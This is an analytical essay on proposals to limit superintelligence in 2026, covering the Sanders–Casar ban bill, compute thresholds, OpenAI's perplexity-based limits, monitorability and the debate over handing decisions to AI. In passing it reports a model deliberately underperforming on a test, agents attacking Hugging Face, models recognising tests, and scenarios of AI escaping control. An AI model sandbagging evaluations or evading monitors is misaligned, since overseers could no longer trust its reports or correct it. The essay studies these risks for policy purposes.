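In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major laboratory did. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the letter and Aguirre now leads, published the shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement sets no time limit and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, were among the first to sign.

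Neither condition has a procedure for deciding when it has been met. Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree on most of the relevant questions, so someone would have to decide whose agreement counts as a consensus. A government could appoint a panel and set a voting rule, but its choice of panel would then largely determine when the prohibition ended. The conditions may also be circular, because the most convincing evidence that superintelligence is controllable would come from building it. Supporters would reply that developers should at least be able to explain the behaviour of today's models first, which nobody can do yet.

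The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the Statement. About 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and only 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. The sampling error on the 64% is about two points either way, but the wording is a bigger problem. Few people will tell a pollster that they want a technology before it is proven safe, and the 64% combines people who would wait for proof with people who would never build it. The poll is good evidence that very few Americans want superhuman AI developed as fast as possible, but much weaker evidence that they would support a particular ban after hearing opponents describe its drawbacks.

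That spring, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the summary of an earlier bill from Sanders, quoted the 2023 letter and the Statement to support a halt to building new AI data centres. His next bill targeted AI systems themselves.

### What the bill would do

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538.

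The sponsors based their case on the summer's security incidents and on the companies' own statements. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and claims that none had taken "meaningful steps" to back this up. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August. But the sponsors object to companies deciding for themselves when to pause and resume, as OpenAI did.

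The central provision forbids anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. The ban is stricter than the Statement's because it is permanent. Scientific consensus would not lift it, although a later Congress could repeal it.

A second ban covers systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar told reporters the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this step, so it makes sense for a ban on superintelligence to start there.

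The third provision is a pause that would begin as soon as the bill became law. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new department would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model, and developers use it partly to teach released models to refuse newly discovered misuses, so a pause without exceptions would leave known faults in place.

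The pause has no end date and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A president could therefore prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and having the department issue weak rules. The Senate could also prolong it by refusing to confirm a secretary.

After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department, Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Companies would submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. The department could also order them to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or shut it down, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*,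 adds that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

The bill relies mostly on institutional control. A company with a charter and an approved plan could build systems well above 10²⁵ operations, and only above the highest level would the bill ban development regardless of safeguards. This resembles nuclear regulation, in which governments license reactors and ban private bombs, more than a general cap on AI.

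The penalties also follow the nuclear model. People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. A company could forfeit its assets and intellectual property or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a forced dissolution. Recklessness is a sensible standard because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. The standard would apply to an executive who ignored signs that a training run was going too far, but perhaps not to one who tested carefully and was surprised.

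Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

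The bill had little chance in a Congress with Republican majorities. The day before the bill was introduced, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing of new models. In November both versions were still in their original committees. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original House sponsor, wants Democrats to put it at the top of their agenda "on day 1".

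### Which systems count as superintelligent

The definition of artificial superintelligence changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. The sponsors' summary of 3 September defined it as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. In the press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the system must exceed human performance across most domains.

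The first version described something close to AGI. Astra went on sale the day that version appeared, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that day that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the sponsors had proposed to ban it. The second version's definition is closer to what researchers mean by superintelligence, though a system could meet it without being far ahead of people.

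Neither version specifies which humans it refers to. The table gives a rough reading of how each version, and the separate threshold for the pause, would apply to three existing systems.

| System | Definition of 3 September | Definition of 23 September | At least 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Arguably covered, if the standard is a typical person | Probably not covered | Yes, by outside estimates |
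| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Probably covered | Arguably covered if the standard is a typical person, probably not if it is the best expert in each field | Almost certainly |

If the standard were an organised group of experts, the later definition would cover none of these systems. But a court might well choose the typical person instead, since the word "human" does not suggest an expert. Astra's developers could then face legal action, and so might the developers of any model that outperforms an ordinary adult at most office tasks.

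The dropped phrase about easy modification matters as well. OpenAI tripled a model's score on a puzzle test by changing two settings in the software around it. If regulators judged a system only as sold, a company could stay below the legal limit by leaving out software that its customers could add in an afternoon. Counting every easy modification would make the law much harder to evade, but also harder to apply, because regulators would have to guess which modifications customers might think of.

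Both versions also cover a system that could disempower humanity, however it compares with people at ordinary tasks. No one can test for this directly, so a regulator would have to test for component abilities, such as breaking into well-protected networks or evading a shutdown, and judge when a system had enough of them to qualify. Whether it qualifies also depends on what it is connected to. A mediocre program with authority over nuclear missiles could destroy more than an excellent one with no connections, so this part of the definition mixes capability with power. The summary had also included "undermining" the US government, which might have covered a system that was merely very good at political persuasion. The later press release mentions only overthrowing it.

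The ban on precursors might affect more systems than the ban on superintelligence. A poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs. More seriously, Astra deliberately did badly on a test without its examiners noticing, though only because they had told it to. Every leading model of 2026 probably qualifies if "deceive humans" means being able to deceive, but far fewer do if it means deceiving people without instructions, and the department would then need a way to identify them.

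Supporters can fairly reply that legislatures often pass broad definitions and leave an agency to make them precise. American competition law has worked for more than a century with terms such as "restraint of trade", which courts interpreted case by case. But that took decades, and a firm that restrained trade could be broken up afterwards. The bill is meant to stop a system before it exists, so developers need to know in advance where the line is, which is why the pause relies on a numerical threshold.

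### Counting operations

A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before starting it, and the chips it needs are expensive, power-hungry and hard to hide. Tests of capability lack these advantages. But the number of operations measures how much computation went into training a model, not what the model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing.

The industry is already well past the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, a model that seemed modest by 2026. The European Union uses the same threshold, but only to impose extra duties. S. 2938, a Senate bill from the previous year's session, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and would require federal testing of systems above it, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation.

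Any fixed threshold also weakens with time, because researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computation. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, then after t years a run that stays within a cap of C operations can do what would have taken

C × gᵗ

operations when the cap was set. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that efficiency in language models was roughly tripling each year. At that rate a cap permits what once took ten times as much computation after log 10 / log 3 years, or about 2.1. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, this would take about 1.3 years.

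| Years after the cap takes effect | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency grows sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 36 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 216 times |
| 5 | 243 times | 7,776 times |

The tenfold difference between the two Senate bills therefore amounts to only about two years of progress. Even under Aguirre's much higher cap of 10²⁷, developers could in two years train a model that now takes 10²⁸. These estimates are uncertain, and some of the gains may appear only in very large runs. If so, a cap would stay effective for longer than the table suggests.

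To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap. A limit of 10²⁵ operations, divided by three each year, would fall in a little over three years to about 3 × 10²³, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Enforcement would get harder at every step. An H100 chip in a typical training run performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them need about a month to reach 10²⁵. Only a large company or a government has that many, and inspectors could find them. Reaching 3 × 10²³ in a month takes only about 300 chips, which many universities and medium-sized firms could rent.

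The bill allows for some of this by having the secretary adjust the threshold every year. But the secretary would face steady pressure to raise it from companies that wanted to train larger models and from people who objected that the law now covered ordinary software.

The count of training operations also leaves out what happens after training. A model can do better on a hard problem if its user lets it reason for longer, and a small model can learn a good deal by imitating a large one's answers. Aguirre's separate limit on operations per second partly deals with longer reasoning. The count doesn't account for learning by imitation unless regulators add the large model's training operations to the small one's total.

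For these reasons, a compute threshold works best as a way for regulators to identify which systems to examine. Europe already uses one this way, and the bill would mostly do the same after the pause. A permanent ceiling on compute would either be too high within a few years or be so low that governments would have to police a large part of the world's computing. Setting the limit relative to human capability, as OpenAI suggested in November, avoids the problem of changing efficiency, but regulators would again have to measure capability, which is difficult.

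### Foreign rivals

The most common objection to the bill is that China would continue its own AI development. Trump said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" two days before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Washington. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

The strength of this objection depends on whether the winner would control what it built. Suppose a country values being the only one with a controlled superintelligence at +100, a rival being the only one with it at −100, anyone losing control at −1,000, and neither building it at 0. Let p be the chance that the builder keeps control.

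If the rival has stopped, building is worth 100p − 1,000(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than about 91%. A country less confident than that should stop too. If the rival is building, stopping leaves the danger in place and ensures that the rival comes first. Joining the race gives the country an even chance of winning, so building is the better choice for any p above zero.

Each side therefore wants to do whatever the other does, whether that is stopping or racing. The figures are invented, but the result holds for a wide range of them, as long as both sides think loss of control is reasonably likely and much worse than losing the race. In that situation, a promise to stop does little unless each side can reliably check that the other is keeping it. Checking won't help if one side is nearly certain that it can control superintelligence, because that side would rather race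 in any case. So the disagreement about China is partly about whether superintelligence can be controlled, and Trump and Sanders start from opposite assumptions about that.

Sanders compares the task to nuclear arms control, pointing out that Ronald Reagan detested communism but still negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere, and to use export controls in the meantime. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement from Xi's visit, covering "basic inspections and safety standards".

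The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published a detailed draft of such a treaty in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in registered facilities that inspectors could visit.

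The arithmetic supports a number as small as 16. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 chips need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so someone with an unregistered set could hardly complete a forbidden run. If training efficiency tripled every year, though, after 2.1 years the same chips could match that run in about six months. The drafters know this, and their treaty would also ban research into more efficient training and other work that leads towards superintelligence. Sanders and Casar list no such research ban in their summary.

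A research ban is the most troubling part of the design, and the rest may depend on it. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily tell whether three people with a whiteboard are working on a better algorithm. A government that tried to find out would need to watch its scientists closely. Nuclear weapons were easier to control by treaty, because a better bomb design doesn't help a country without uranium or plutonium, whereas a better training method reduces the number of chips a country needs.

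One argument for the treaty is that the supply of chips is unusually concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. A coalition that included the Netherlands and Taiwan could slow a country that refused to join, probably for years, even if it could never stop that country. Whether the delay is enough depends on what people would do with it, as the inequality for waiting implies.

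### Lost benefits and concentrated power

About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that a superintelligent scientist might help to cure. Anyone who thinks such a system is near and probably controllable will expect a ban to do great harm. Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes for "medical breakthroughs" from the systems it permits. Aguirre also expects narrow tools to bring most of the benefits. They may be right about drug design, where specialised models already do well, but they have less evidence in mathematics, where general-purpose models have produced the most striking results.

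Bostrom gave a different answer in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that if humanity survives, so many people could live in the future that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The calculation counts people who don't yet exist as much as those who do, so a utilitarian who accepts it could justify a long ban with almost any estimate of the danger. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would need a fairly high estimate, because most of those people would die before any cure arrived if it were delayed by fifty years.

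The last major objection is that a ban gives too much power to whoever enforces it. The department could decide which companies may operate in the industry and order their systems shut down, and the president could fire its secretary at will. The pause would also protect the market leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling the models they had already released, while a smaller competitor could not release a better one it was developing.

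The sponsors reply that power over AI is already concentrated in "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" whom nobody elected. A cabinet secretary at least answers to Congress and the courts. Aguirre argues that superintelligence would not give its builders power for long, because the system would absorb it, and so it would stop mattering whether that power had been concentrated in public or private hands. Only people who already accept that such a system would escape control will find this persuasive. People who think it could be controlled have more reason to worry about who controls it, and for them a ban with an exception for one favoured builder would be the worst outcome.

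The bill could leave the government itself free to build the superintelligence that companies may not. According to the sponsors' summary, it would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence, but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government. Unless the bill clearly binds federal agencies, the armed forces could claim to be exempt. Chinese negotiators would surely ask about this, and inspections of military data centres would probably be the hardest part of any treaty to agree on.

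## OpenAI's proposal of November 2026: limits on how far AI may exceed people

The Sanders bill would forbid companies to build superintelligence at all. On 30 November 2026 one of those companies proposed a looser rule. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they want developers to agree on how far it may exceed people. They propose two principles:

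- There should be limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits may change over time.
- Before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards.

A human-level ceiling would forbid the systems Altman and Brockman want to build, since they are asking how far above people AI should go. Institutional control alone would allow a system of any intelligence as long as its safeguards worked, but under OpenAI's proposal, a system with excellent safeguards could still be too far ahead of people.

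NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints a post in which Altman wrote that the limits can rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow". The second condition could weaken the limits a great deal if "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI. People become more capable slowly without AI, but those who use it become more capable whenever someone releases a better model, so each model would raise the limit for the next one. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the proper comparison is with people who use AI, the limits might never stop anyone from building a more capable model.

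### Why alignment might not be enough

Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. The reason Altman gives in his post is that "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

Suppose a government asks such a system to redesign the electricity grid, and the system honestly tries to do what the government wants. No official can understand the plan, but the last ten plans worked well, so the minister approves it. By the twentieth plan, nobody remembers how to run the grid without the system. Nobody lied, and a person approved every plan, but the officials can no longer tell a good plan from a bad one. Good's 1970 scenario works much the same way.

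A perfectly aligned system would prevent this if alignment covers everything people want, including how they want to govern themselves. If people wanted to stay in control, the system would keep its plans simple enough to check and warn them when they were becoming dependent. Alignment that only means carrying out a task as the user intends would not be enough, since the minister's system met that standard by delivering the good grid the minister asked for. Even the broader kind of alignment leaves open whose wishes count, and a system that served one company perfectly could take control away from everyone else.

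### How perplexity works

Altman and Brockman want to set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model reads a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came. If there are N of them, with probabilities p, then

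perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p).

Suppose the model gave every correct token a probability of 0.25. Each logarithm is ln 0.25, about −1.386, so the average is also −1.386. Reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives e^1.386, which is 4. The model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which would be 1.386 in this example. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities the company associates with each score. The two middle columns below convert the scores, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

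| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Unknown |

These seemingly small differences multiply over a text. Over 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 assigns the actual text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 did.

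Pachocki thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data, and that later training and prompting mainly draw it out. This is plausible because prediction can require understanding. For example, it is easier to predict the next line of a program if you know what the program is meant to do. But models' prediction scores and abilities may have improved together without one causing the other. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the breakthroughs in mathematics but asks how much of the gain, if any, shows up in perplexity.

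A limit on perplexity, unlike a cap on training compute, doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient, because better training methods also lower perplexity. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, made this point in a reply that thezvi quotes. Developers can also track perplexity during training and stop before it crosses the limit, which they can't do with tests of a finished model.

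### What the score misses

The score depends on the text the model is predicting. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI uses a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. A model could predict that code well and legal documents badly. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it. OpenAI admits that the sample is small.

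Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but a limit would also give a company that wanted to keep training a reason to want a lower score. To get one, it could leave most code out of the first stage of training and add it later. An outside body could make this harder by testing models on varied texts that it kept secret.

Developers also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text. One splits it into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.8 per token, while the other splits it into 200 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.0. Both total 200, so the models predict the passage equally well, but their log-perplexities differ by nearly as much as those of GPT-3.5 and the model that solved open problems.

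This fault is fairly easy to fix. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring bits per byte, which divides the total by the length of the text. Both models in the example then score about 0.29. Microsoft has already reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. That figure can be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies use the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data.

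What happens after the first stage of training is much harder to account for. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's own warning that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizons for the leading models rose from minutes to hours. A 2023 agreement among developers to stop slightly below GPT-4's score would probably have allowed nearly all of that progress.

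A model's perplexity also doesn't reflect what people connect the model to or how many copies they run. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that it cannot show what an agent will do with an API key, a code that gives software access to another system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had the same perplexity if OpenAI had run one of them instead of 1,200. O'Shei would rather set limits by testing in isolated environments whether models complete dangerous tasks or exceed their permissions. Such tests measure dangerous behavior more directly, but Astra has shown that a model can deliberately do badly on one.

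No one knows how low the score can go, either. Some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero. Moving from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. A regulator could therefore allow a step that looks tiny but produces a very different system.

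Nobody can tell from the score which abilities will come next. Yudkowsky observed that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki agrees that this was not obvious in advance. He expects further transformative abilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70 and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

### Human level on this scale

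Altman and Brockman want limits set relative to people, so it matters how people score on the measures used for AI. Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues compared people and language models at predicting text in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). In one experiment, people guessed the next token in passages from the web. In another, they judged how likely the real next token was compared with an alternative, which let the researchers estimate human perplexity. In both experiments, people did consistently worse than even a small version of GPT-3.

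The participants had little practice at predicting tokens, and most people never think in tokens. Someone who trained for months might do much better. But the smallest GPT-3 could not hold a sensible conversation for long, let alone do a job, so a model can be superhuman at prediction and still be far below people at almost everything else.

Models passed people on this measure years ago, so perplexity cannot be used to locate human level, and a score of 0.70 does not correspond to any particular distance above it. The comparison with IQ is misleading because psychologists define IQ by how a person scores relative to other people, and OpenAI's scale does not include people's scores. Developers could still pick a score and use other tests to compare models at that score with people, but a limit relative to people would then depend mostly on those tests.

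### Monitorability as a condition

Altman and Brockman think the conditions for passing the first threshold should concern monitorability, or how well overseers can tell what a model is doing and why. Most monitoring now relies on the reasoning a model writes out, and OpenAI already finds Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. Pachocki proposes that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a definite milestone, such as a replacement for this kind of monitoring.

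He is in a hurry because he thinks AI could discover many better training methods in quick succession as soon as 2027. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and he doubts that AI will improve monitoring quickly enough to keep up.

This condition would make the level of AI capability that developers may build depend on how well people can monitor it, which a limit on the number of training operations cannot do. Development could continue only as fast as monitoring improved.

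A usable rule would need a pass mark. Testers could tell a new model to sabotage its work in secret and count how often the monitor noticed. If the monitor caught all 300 independent attempts, the testers could be 95% confident that it would miss no more than 1% of attempts of that kind. They would learn less about tricks they had not thought of, and the model might not use its best tricks in the test.

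Monitoring also does little to help in the case of the minister and the grid. Officials might see every step of a system's reasoning and find nothing dishonest, yet still be unable to judge whether the plan was wise. Altman seems to recognise this, as his post says that monitorability and alignment will limit progress in the near term, but that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

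### What other developers propose

Pressure to slow down also came from employees. In July 2026, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) counts the letter among the earlier calls behind the proposal. The letter is not binding, but AI companies compete hard for staff. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) quotes Amodei's account of how he uses this competition. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

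Amodei had called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September. He wanted companies to accept embedded outside evaluators. He also wanted democratic governments to regulate the pace together with the industry, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day as OpenAI's essay, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and he therefore asks for a law.

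Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law Amodei proposes. Companies would assess each new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a training run. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, which developers could exceed only if safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers these thresholds to caps on computing power but, like OpenAI, does not suggest specific values.

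He also proposes a speed limit on self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. This would hardly matter if new generations arrived once a year. If AI ever cut the time between generations to a month, a 90-day wait would limit self-improvement to about four rounds a year, though it would not limit how much the models improved in each round.

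Amodei, though, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Casar, the House sponsor of the ban, answered, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." That is a fair reply to OpenAI, whose essay asks developers to agree on standards, but less fair to Amodei, who was asking for a law, though a weaker one than Casar's.

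Suleyman wants to restrict the kind of system that companies build. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) he described AI that would far exceed people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, but work within limits and with little autonomy. His position is close to Aguirre's and has the same weakness, since customers can add autonomy later. It would also let AI far exceed people in medicine, which a general limit relative to people might not allow.

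### The dispute over "handoverism"

Altman and Brockman wrote their essay during an argument about "handoverism", the idea that people should plan to hand over important decisions to AI. In early November Altman wrote that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Later that month Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that many people at Anthropic thought superintelligent AI should take over some of humanity's decisions, and that executives at other companies were objecting.

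thezvi reprints Amodei's answer. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". In his view, the argument against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI. He also thought that letting AI build its successors too autonomously might need limits, because it could then improve faster than people could control it. thezvi confirms that this matches Amodei's public record, but found an Anthropic slide from 2023 that leaned the other way.

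Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also rejected what the policy writer Dean Ball calls "the silent consensus" supporting a handover. The writer Ruxandra Teslo thinks the consensus is real and breaks with Silicon Valley's history, because now "the stated goal of tech is to reduce human agency". Altman and Brockman state the opposite goal, that AI should "maximize human empowerment".

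An OpenAI employee who posts as roon explained how a handover to AI could happen even if nobody defended it. "It is easy to be against handoff in principle", he wrote, but embracing the coming world of machines has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades. If that is true, managers who insist on checking an AI's decisions will lose ground to those who don't. A limit on intelligence would not prevent this by itself, because a company can hand its decisions to a mediocre system if the system is cheap enough. Preventing it would take rules about who may make which decisions.

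Boaz Barak, also at OpenAI, thinks people will lose control on the present course. He wants them to stay in charge by using well-behaved AI systems to watch the others and keep dangerous ones from getting too capable. As thezvi notes, this plan would work only if something limited how fast AI improves, and Barak has no good way to limit it.

### No number and no enforcer

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a similar complaint by Reuters about Pachocki's safety milestone. In a commentary with the same title as the essay, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education researcher Stephen Downes calls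 the essay a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

Altman anticipates some of this in his post, calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Pachocki said he would like an industry standard to specify the first limit and what developers must achieve before exceeding it. He could have suggested a first limit of 0.70 himself. That figure would follow from his argument, since he expects transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

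OpenAI was more definite about enforcement three years earlier. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability, backed by a new organisation. OpenAI also thought that an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would probably have to inspect the most capable projects. Although this was optimistic in 2023, OpenAI had at least specified who would check compliance.

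The companies have commercial reasons both to support and to oppose a shared limit. Publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands, and Altman and Brockman say that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A shared limit would remove the disadvantage of being careful, but it would hurt the leading company most, because rivals could catch up while it waited at the threshold. Axios reported that many people in the industry consider Anthropic the leader, so OpenAI might gain from a shared limit even if its safety concerns are sincere. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break competition law unless a government approved it.

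The companies' release schedules are a reason to be sceptical of their calls for restraint. Altman wrote in early November that the need for human control should constrain AI progress, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two weeks later. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". But it has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Six weeks is about a third of the time METR's time horizons have been taking to double.

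Other companies can show whether they take the proposal seriously by publishing comparable scores, as Microsoft has done. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hoped that more companies would follow. Anthropic may have a legal reason to wait. According to thezvi, securities rules restrict what the company can disclose until 14 December.
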